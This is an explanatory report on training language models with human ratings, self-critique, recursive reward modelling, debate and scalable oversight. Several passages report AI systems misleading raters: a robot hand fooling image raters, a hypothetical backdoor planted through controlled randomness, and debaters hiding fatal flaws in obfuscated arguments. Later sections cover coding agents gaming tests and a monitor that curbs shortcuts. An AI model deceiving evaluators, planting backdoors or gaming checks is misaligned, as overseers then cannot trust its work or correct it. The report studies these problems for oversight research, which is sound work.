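# Self-critique and recursive reward modelling: using a language model's criticism of its own answers to train it

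## Why human ratings fall short and what critique adds

Self-critique is a method of training language models in which a model criticises its own answers, people read those criticisms while rating the answers, and the ratings guide the next round of training. It belongs to a more general scheme called recursive reward modelling, in which people train each new model with the help of assistants they trained earlier, in the same way, on easier tasks. The usual way to make a language model do what its users want is to train it using human ratings, but people cannot reliably rate work they cannot check. Both methods address this weakness.

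### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the name George W. Bush, followed by scraps of web pages about executive orders, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

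Lambert credits the success of ChatGPT to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a part of that further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built the best-known early version, OpenAI's InstructGPT, from the language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair records which answer a person preferred.

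From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. A formula ties that number to human choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards. The researchers trained the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the fitted reward averages over a lot of disagreement.

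In the last step the researchers trained the language model itself against the reward model. The model in training is called the policy: a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability to every possible answer. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation Lambert uses, slightly simplified, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

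E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy gives to it, and E stands for the average over many of both. The second term is a penalty for drift. π_ref is the model as it stood before this step, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from it. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy that trains hard enough against it will find answers that score well and are in fact worse, a failure known as over-optimisation.

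Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, but most of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way.

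### When the rater misses a flaw

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a flaw that a human rater could easily miss. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's path starts with that name. The test looks right and works on the cases most people would try. But files in a folder called /safedir_old also pass, and an attacker can get around the test with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. A rater who misses these flaws gives the answer a good rating. The reward model then assigns high reward to code of this kind, and the policy learns to write more of it.

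Under the two formulas, a small error in human judgement can become a large error in the trained model. Suppose answer a contains an error that raters do not notice, answer b is correct, and six raters in ten prefer a because it sounds more confident. The reward model that best fits these ratings scores a higher than b by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy that maximises the training objective multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a rather than b by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 for an illustrative β of 0.1. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the flawed one 98% of the time. More ratings from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. The penalty for drift does not correct the mistake either, because it depends on distance from the starting model, not on whether the answers are correct.

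A policy can learn to mislead human raters without setting out to deceive them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand trying to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. Training language models on human ratings similarly favours answers that sound confident or agree with the rater, and it rewards misleading answers whenever they fool the rater.

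Casper and colleagues think better raters would only partly fix this. Raters make simple mistakes because they are tired, hurried or paid by the example, and better working arrangements can reduce such mistakes. But people also give poor feedback on hard tasks even when they have all the information and plenty of time, and a persuasive answer can mislead them. The survey classes both problems as fundamental limitations, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove them.

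Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they have defined it in two different ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined it as the problem of training a system when fully evaluating its work takes too long to do often. In the paper's example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on that check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of what a task requires.

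The solution depends on whether human raters lack time or skill. If they lack time, they can still judge an occasional answer correctly by checking it carefully, and the task is to use a few such checks to guide a lot of training. If they lack skill, even a careful check may be wrong, so they need help with the judging itself. This report uses "scalable oversight" for both cases, to mean any way of keeping human supervision accurate on work that people cannot judge well unaided.

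### A critique and what it changes

One form of help is a written critique, a statement in ordinary language of what is wrong with a particular answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. In one example, the task was to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders, does everything himself and takes the narrator adventuring. The story ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The summary describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, which would seem accurate to anyone who skimmed the text or had never heard of Minecraft. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The repaired summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft and changes little else.

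A rater who has seen the critique only needs to look back at the passage and find the word "Minecraft". Without it, the rater would have had to suspect that something was missing and then work out what. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about programs, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding one. The approach depends on this difference in effort, which also explains why they wanted sentences and not just a score. If a model marks the summary as flawed without saying why, the rater has to either trust the label or search for the flaw unaided. The rater can check a specific complaint and may find that it is false.

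In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer also writes the critique. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on both tasks, reasoning that the critic should then have access to whatever the writer of the answer had access to. If the model can represent that its summary leaves out the video game, it could report the omission in its critique. It may still fail to do so, and its critiques will miss any flaw it cannot recognise.

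With critiques, training becomes a loop. The policy answers a prompt, and the same model, acting as critic, critiques the answer. A person reads both and rates the answer. The reward model learns from these assisted ratings instead of unaided ones, and the policy trains against that reward model as in ordinary RLHF. If the assisted ratings are more accurate, the new policy should be better at the original task. People can also rate the critiques by whether they point out real flaws, and those ratings can train the critic in the same way. The next round then starts with answers that are harder to fault and a critic that is better at finding faults. The loop keeps working only if the critic's improvement keeps up with the policy's.

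### From a named problem to automated critics

Amodei and colleagues wrote about scalable oversight in 2016 with robots and video games in mind, and most of their suggestions concerned learning from a reward that the system sees only some of the time. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a system trained on human feedback would help people judge the next, more capable system, and so on. They offered this as a research direction whose success was "not guaranteed", and they left open whether one assistant's mistakes would grow into larger ones in the system it helped to train.

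Jan Leike, the first author of that proposal, was at OpenAI by 2022 and co-wrote the work on self-critique, which covered only the early part of the loop. The models learned to write critiques by imitating human examples, and people found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them, but the researchers did not train a policy on the resulting judgements. They also tested the method on an easy task that people could already check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of the summaries.

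OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) describes the reliance on accurate human evaluation as a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF and says the company's main work on assisting evaluators is based on recursive reward modelling. Its examples include the self-critique model and a model that helps people judge summaries of whole books by first summarising the chapters. It also warns that help from an AI system can amplify even subtle biases in that system.

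In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code rather than summaries, using RLHF instead of imitation. They had contractors rate critiques, trained a reward model on the ratings, and used it to train CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, a serious fault in an assistant meant to make raters more accurate.

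Critic models have spread quickly since 2025, and human ratings have played a shrinking part in their training. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used no human ratings. Its critic comments on a program, another model revises the program using the comment, and the critic earns a reward if the revision passes a set of automatic tests. Mathematical proofs in ordinary language have no such tests, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with human scores. Mathematicians scored both proofs and a model's lists of the flaws in them. By the last two rounds of training, an automated procedure had entirely replaced the human scoring. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

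Three papers from 2026 extend the idea. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues have a weaker model criticise a stronger one, because the weaker model may be able to suggest a useful revision even when it cannot reliably pick the right answer. In *AudioRSI*, a model that reasons about sound compares its own lines of reasoning, and the results add to its reward for correct answers. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* covers writing tasks that have no automatic check, and uses another model to judge whether a critique found a real weakness and led to an improvement.

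In the 2022 proposal, critiques were meant to help a person judge a model's answers. These newer systems use similar methods, but in most of them the critiques go straight to another model or into a reward, and people supply the tests, the marking scheme or the first batch of scores. Oversight in which critiques help a person judge has been slower to move from research into use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

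## How recursive reward modelling works, level by level

Leike and colleagues designed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results people cannot judge on their own. Some results are too technical for most users to read, such as machine code, or too complex to evaluate, such as a corporate network or a folded protein. Others may have effects that appear only much later, such as a new gene introduced into an ecosystem.

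### The procedure

The user first trains an agent (a policy, meaning a model that answers or acts), A1, with ordinary RLHF, rating its outputs without help. The user then trains a second agent, A2, on a harder task, and A1 helps the user rate A2's outputs. In general, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k), and the reward model for A(k) learns from these assisted judgements.

An assistant might help by looking up background information, summarising a large body of data, interpreting the internal workings of A(k), or solving a small subproblem the user gives it. Saunders and colleagues later chose written critiques as the form of help.

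The user splits up only the evaluation, not the task. In the forum discussion under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post announcing the proposal, a reader who had missed this asked how the method would divide the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 between agents. Jan Leike replied that the example sounded like a different method. In recursive reward modelling, one agent would do the whole sum, and another would help the user decide whether the result was right. The 2018 paper always gives the assistant the lower number, because the user trains it first, but Leike's reply called the agent doing the task A1 and the assistant A2. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, starts counting at A0.

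Leike and colleagues thought it might work better to train all the agents together rather than one after another, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will have to help judge. The agents may also share one set of weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A1 and A2 are then two roles for a single model, as in self-critique, and the user rewards the model differently in each role.

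The proposal assumes that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning already picks up concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, if it has enough labelled examples. The proposal also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question, but they expect evaluation to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation.

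If evaluating a task is easier than doing it, which is disputed, the user can train agents to do things the user cannot do. Helping to evaluate a task should also be easier than doing it. Each assistant then has a simpler job than the agent it helps to evaluate, and the chain can end with a job that a person can judge without help.

### Splitting up the evaluation

The paper's first example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate them properly, the user would have to read all of every novel the agent wrote in training. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than the book itself, and most educated people could do it. The other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, which an assistant reviews.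 In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) broke the review into separate questions: whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct.

Leike described a case with more levels in the Future of Life Institute's interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). An agent designs a computer chip too complicated for even an expert to follow in full. The user can still say what matters about a chip, such as its speed and how it handles heat, and can train one assistant to report on each. If the user cannot judge the heat report either, they ask what would make it good and train further assistants on those questions. They continue until they reach questions they can answer just by looking, then start training from the bottom up. A single reward model then learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people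 and assistants, so the user doesn't have to run the tree on everything the main agent does.

Leike guessed that three to five levels would be enough for many tasks. He thought the method was a poor fit for moral philosophy because he could not see a bottom level where hard evidence would settle a question.

In the novel example, a user who relies on a plot summary can't see a plot hole that the summary hides, so their rating of the novel is only as good as the summary. A specific critique has an advantage over a summary because the user can check the one point it raises in the novel itself.

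### Two levels on one piece of code

McAleese and colleagues' example, a function that should open only files inside /safedir, is small enough to follow through two levels. A2's task is to write the function, and A1's is to critique A2's code.

A2 produces the flawed version, which uses Python's `startswith()` to check only the start of the file's path. A1's criticism is that a similarly named directory or a symbolic link would get around this test. The user can confirm the point about names in about a minute, without being a security expert, by trying a path such as `/safedir_old/notes.txt` and seeing the function open the file.

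The user now rates the critique highly because it identified a real flaw, and that rating goes into the reward model that trains A1. The user gives the code a low rating because it has a security hole, and that rating goes into the reward model that trains A2. If A1 had instead claimed that the test also lets in a folder called /SAFEDIR, the user could have tried that path, seen the function reject it, and given the critique a low rating without lowering the code's rating.

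A1 is therefore rewarded for critiques that the user finds correct and useful, and A2 is rewarded for code in which the user finds nothing wrong after reading A1's critique. Without A1, the user would judge A2's code unaided and might well approve the `startswith()` version. McAleese and colleagues trained only A1 this way. The ratings of A2's code are hypothetical and illustrate what the recursive scheme would add.

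The critique in their example also recommended using another Python function, `os.path.commonpath()`, or something more robust. That function finds the folder that two paths have in common. For /safedir_old/notes.txt and /safedir, it returns only the top-level folder, so the new test correctly refuses the file. But the function compares names and does not follow links. A link inside /safedir to a password file elsewhere would still get through unless the program first resolved the link to its real path. A user could easily approve the critique without noticing this gap. A third level would train another assistant to find faults in critiques. In the paper's numbering, the new assistant would become A1, the critic A2 and the programmer A3.

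### An answer that no critique defeats

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared such levels to a hierarchy of problems in complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Leike and colleagues adapted the comparison to recursive reward modelling.

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating is often easier than producing. They support this with an idea that computer scientists widely believe, which is that the class NP contains problems that are not in the class P. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the work grows with the square of the size, a problem twice as big takes four times as long. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or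 not it can find one that fast. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. With 20 points there are about 60 million billion possible round trips, but checking one takes only 20 steps.

Training on unaided ratings resembles a problem in NP. The agent looks for an answer the user approves, and the user only has to check it. If φ(x) means "the user approves answer x", the question is whether ∃x φ(x), that is, whether such an answer exists.

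With a critic, the user approves or rejects x after reading a critique y, so the statement becomes φ(x, y). The question is now whether

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or, in words, whether there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, the user still approves x. The symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") are called quantifiers, and they alternate because the two agents want opposite things. A2 looks for an answer that will survive, and A1 looks for a critique that will sink it. The `startswith()` code fails the test, because the critique about /safedir_old sinks it.

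No person could read every possible critique, and the user doesn't have to. If A1 always finds the most damaging one and the user still approves the answer after that one exchange, then no other critique would have changed the verdict.

Each further level adds a quantifier:

| Levels | Question | What the user judges | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | φ | Nothing: the user supplies answers and the model imitates them | P |
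| 1 | ∃x φ(x) | Answers, without help | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) | Critiques without help; answers with critiques in view | Σ₂P |
| 3 | ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z) | Critiques of critiques without help; critiques and answers with help | Σ₃P |

These classes form the polynomial hierarchy, and n levels of recursive reward modelling correspond to its nth level. Leike and colleagues add that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. They think this suggests the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

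The comparison assumes that the human judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake, and that the models have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only". Real judges tend to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. A complexity class also doesn't mark the limit of what a person can do, because it describes how work grows as problems get larger without end. For example, a person can solve a small route puzzle by eye even though the general problem is hard. Addition is in P, but a person can't add up a billion numbers.

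Trained models also fall short of the ideal. In the discussion under Vika's post, Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate, called the analogy "loose" because training does not really find the best output at each step. This matters most for the critic, A1. If a perfect A1 finds no critique that would convince the user to reject the code, none exists, but a real A1 may have missed the flaw. Even a perfect A1 could not help with a flaw that the user would fail to recognise after reading about it.

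The theoretical result also depends on the details of the idealisation. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) credits recursive reward modelling with reaching NP. Hubinger also proved that it reaches PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and then, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, that it reaches EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. In the proof for EXP, a person works out one step of a calculation from the model's answers about the step before, and the chain can run back through exponentially many steps. A single wrong answer along the way could spoil the result, so the proof can't be used to estimate what trained models and real people could do together.

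Later theory on debate, a related method, does not require the side that argues for the correct answer to have unlimited computing time. The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) give that side a higher expected score, but the judge is still an algorithm.

### What has to hold at every level

The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the answer that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if it omits one, the agent may push that aspect in any direction. Suppose A1 looks only for ways to reach files outside /safedir. It would find no fault with a function that refuses to open any file, and A2 would earn full reward for useless code. The paper suggests treating the list of criteria as another piece of work to evaluate, with one agent proposing the list and another pointing out what is missing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said he expected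 human experts to write the lists at first, and agents trained to propose them to come only in the "very, very far future". A critic with no fixed list can raise any objection, but it will learn to raise only the kinds that users reward.

Leike and colleagues compare the case for the method to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that if it is true of any number it is also true of the next. Here the statement is that an agent is aligned, meaning it does what the user intends. A1 should be aligned because the user can judge its work directly. If A(k−1) is aligned, its help should make the user's judgements of A(k) accurate. If reward modelling turns accurate judgements into an aligned agent, A(k) is then aligned too.

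Christiano split this step into two claims in the discussion under Vika's post. The first is that combining aligned agents into a more capable system preserves alignment. The second is that training a new agent under that system's supervision also preserves alignment, as long as the supervisor is smart enough compared with the agent. He expected almost all of the difficulty to be in one of the two claims.

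Induction in mathematics carries an exact property from one number to the next, and no trained agent is exactly aligned. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors that holds at every level. A toy calculation shows what this depends on. Let e(k) be the share of wrong judgements at level k, and suppose that

e(k) = c · e(k−1) + d

where d is the error that each level adds by itself and c measures how strongly the assistant's errors carry over. Take d to be 2%, with no earlier errors at level 1. If c is 0.5, the error rate never rises above 4%, however many levels there are. If c is 1.5, it reaches 26% at level 5. Leike and colleagues hoped to dampen errors by using several agents in place of one, or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. They had no measurement of how errors carry over in practice, and Leike said a year later that his team had done little work on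 the question.

### Amplification and debate

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which also uses models to help people supervise models. In this method, people split up the task itself. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an example from Leike and colleagues, the person might ask for the population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage.

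When a model learns by imitation, the person it imitates has to know how to break the question down. In recursive reward modelling, the user only has to know how to judge the answer, and the agent may reach it in a way no person would have thought of. Hubinger sees this as both an advantage and a danger. A model that imitates people working together is fairly easy to picture, even in the limit of perfect training. But Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether a tree of models trained on reward would be aligned, since some of them might have learned to deceive.

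The terms overlap because Christiano uses "iterated amplification" for a general framework that includes recursive reward modelling. The word "recursive" is also ambiguous. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a single model to break a task into subtasks, solve them and evaluate the results, so it splits up the task as well as the evaluation.

In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one side proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until one side has nothing more to say. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a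 lie.

Two-step debate and two levels of recursive reward modelling both correspond to Σ₂P, but people judge different things in each. In the version of debate that Saunders and colleagues describe, a model answers, a model critiques the answer, and a person judges only the critique. The answer counts as bad if the critique is good, and as good otherwise. In recursive reward modelling, the person judges the answer as well. They can agree with a critique and still approve the answer because the fault is trivial, or reject the answer for a fault that the critique did not mention.

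## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

In recursive reward modelling, people judge a capable model's work with help from another model of about the same ability. That help would not be enough if judging an answer took as much skill and effort as writing it. Jan Leike argued in detail that judging is easier in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), a defence of OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluate the results. The plan only needed recursive reward modelling to work well enough to supervise that research, and Leike didn't expect it to keep working as tasks got harder without limit.

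"Easier" can mean that judging takes less time or that it takes less skill, and Leike's examples support the two claims unequally.

### Games, phones and conference papers

Leike starts with problems in NP, such as the round-trip problem. A proposed round trip is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a network has none. The same is true of claims about code. A user can check that a certain input breaks a program by trying it, but checking that no input breaks the program is much harder.

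Leike uses sport as an example of how people can judge a performance without the skill to match it. Spectators who could never play professional football can read the scoreboard, and viewers of the video game StarCraft can see who has the larger army. But the rules of football supply the score, and Leike admits that chess positions can be hard to evaluate. A critic also needs to know where the mistake was, and a spectator can see who is ahead without knowing that.

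Shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, but they can't check whether a nutritional supplement contains the ingredients on its label without laboratory equipment. Leike notes that low-quality products often flood markets where buyers can't judge quality. Similarly, a policy can learn to give poor answers when it trains on ratings from people who can't see its mistakes.

Leike also points out that companies put far less effort into assessing their staff than the staff put into their work. If the assessments were worthless, promotions would be random, and companies that skipped assessments would do better. This suggests that an assessment can provide some information even when it takes much less effort than the work itself. But an employer can watch the results of someone's work for months, while a rater may see an answer for only a few minutes.

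Leike's only figures concern peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), or about 1% of the effort. In an experiment where two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight.

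Leike doesn't say how often the two committees would have agreed by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, both would accept 6.25% and both would reject 56.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee accepts about 11.5% of all papers against the other's judgement, which is nearly half of the papers it accepts. The 94% figure is harder to interpret. If it covers all papers, two committees that each picked 3% at random for the top categories would also agree on 94%.

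The 77% agreement is within the 70–80% range for OpenAI's labellers, though Leike calls it much higher. Labellers choosing between two answers would agree only 50% of the time by chance, so the same percentage reflects more real agreement in their case.

Under these assumptions, the reviewers did better than chance, and in very little time. But they were researchers, so the experiment didn't test judges who know less than the author. Their agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since two committees can both overrate well-presented papers. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

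### Where checking is harder

Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, or run it through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, but it is very difficult to tell whether the resulting data came from a picture of a dog. Whoever made the data could prove it by supplying the key or the original picture, so encryption and hashing mainly make answers hard to judge when they come without evidence.

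Running a program is often the quickest way to find out what it does, but this is unsafe if the program may contain hidden malicious code. Leike thinks that if reviewers can't run the program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. Rice's theorem also suggests that checking can be hard, because it shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never deleting a file. But a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program, and can reject any that is too complicated to follow.

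Answers designed to deceive are another exception. Leike imagines a malicious AI system that writes training code and secretly controls the random numbers the code uses. This lets the system plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick will approve the code. Deception matters more in training than in sport or shopping because training rewards any answer the rater approves, even if it is deceptive.

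Some answers can't be judged without settling another question that is just as hard. Suppose a model recommends a carbon tax over subsidies for clean energy, and a critic objects that the tax would drive heavy industry abroad. To decide whether the objection is right, the user needs to forecast how companies and foreign governments would react. That is no easier than answering the original question, and a critique of the critique would probably rest on another forecast.

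For part of their work on self-critique, Saunders and colleagues chose four artificial tasks, partly because the critiques were easier to evaluate than the answers. In one, the answer is a set of true-or-false values that should satisfy a long logical formula, and the critique names one clause that the values don't satisfy. Experiments on these tasks can show whether models learn to critique, but not how many real tasks share this property.

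### A flaw that nobody can find

A critic might know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They ran debates between people in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which, since anyone who could do that could also find the factors.

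The dishonest debater can split each range again. Ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. A judge who examines any of the others finds that the claim about it is true.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust any argument that depends on it. Their physics debates were more worrying because, as far as they could tell, they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string.

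In their recipe, a debater defends an answer by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments can look much the same, because they can also be long and depend on many steps. A judge who checks individual steps will find all of them correct in an honest argument and almost all of them correct in a dishonest one.

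Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by searching at random, either because the argument is not too large or because only many flaws would overturn it.

### Rejecting what nobody can support

Leike replied that recursive reward modelling could handle the primality example, because people can learn how the fast test works and accept its result as evidence. Leike thought it would be harder to handle a model that writes code based on an intuition it can't justify. The assistant would point out the lack of evidence and the user would discard the code, which avoids a hidden bug but wastes good code whenever the intuition was right. People might then have to use slower code or do the work themselves. Leike thought alignment research could tolerate even a large loss of efficiency of this kind, since it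 doesn't have to compete in a market.

This handles the case where a model offers no evidence, but it helps less with the physics arguments, which come with a lot of evidence, nearly all of it sound. A cautious user would have to reject every long argument that a single hidden mistake could invalidate, including the correct ones. Leike doesn't estimate how many useful answers would be lost.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a debate in which neither model has to find the flaw in an argument. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. The models repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. In each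 round, the prover gains only if it got the direction of the estimator's error right, and its reward grows with the size of the error.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the error shrinks to 0.01, and the prover has almost nothing to gain.

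Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains close to zero using computation comparable to the prover's. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each split produces few subclaims.

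An honest prover, for its part, needs an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if it meets this condition at every split:

if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ · ε

In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so the conclusion can fail at most four times as often as a single study does, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because if each subclaim fails a tenth of the time and no two fail together, the conclusion always fails.

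The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, so fragile arguments leave a much weaker signal to train on. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim.

In theory, this form of debate stops a dishonest model from winning by hiding a flaw. It doesn't rescue every honest argument, a loss Leike was willing to accept, but it gives an exact condition, stability, under which an honest argument can win. It is still unknown whether most questions people care about have stable arguments. An earlier version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way they had defined stability, and three of them later found and fixed it.

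### Coding agents that outgrow their tests

In software, checking an answer may no longer be easier than producing it. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) write in *The Verification Horizon* that, with today's coding agents, reliably verifying a complex solution has become harder than generating one. They argue that every check only approximates what the user wants, and that training widens the gap between the check and what the user wants.

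Developers often reward coding agents for passing tests. The Qwen Team found tests that had nothing to do with the stated task, and others that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Agents also found ways around good tests. In one set of training attempts, agents retrieved an existing solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

The team then trained one model on test results alone and another with a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and penalised shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the first model passed using a flagged shortcut in 29% of attempts, and the second in under 1%. Passes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40% of attempts for the first model to 61% for the second. The same monitor counted the shortcuts, so these figures can't show how many it missed.

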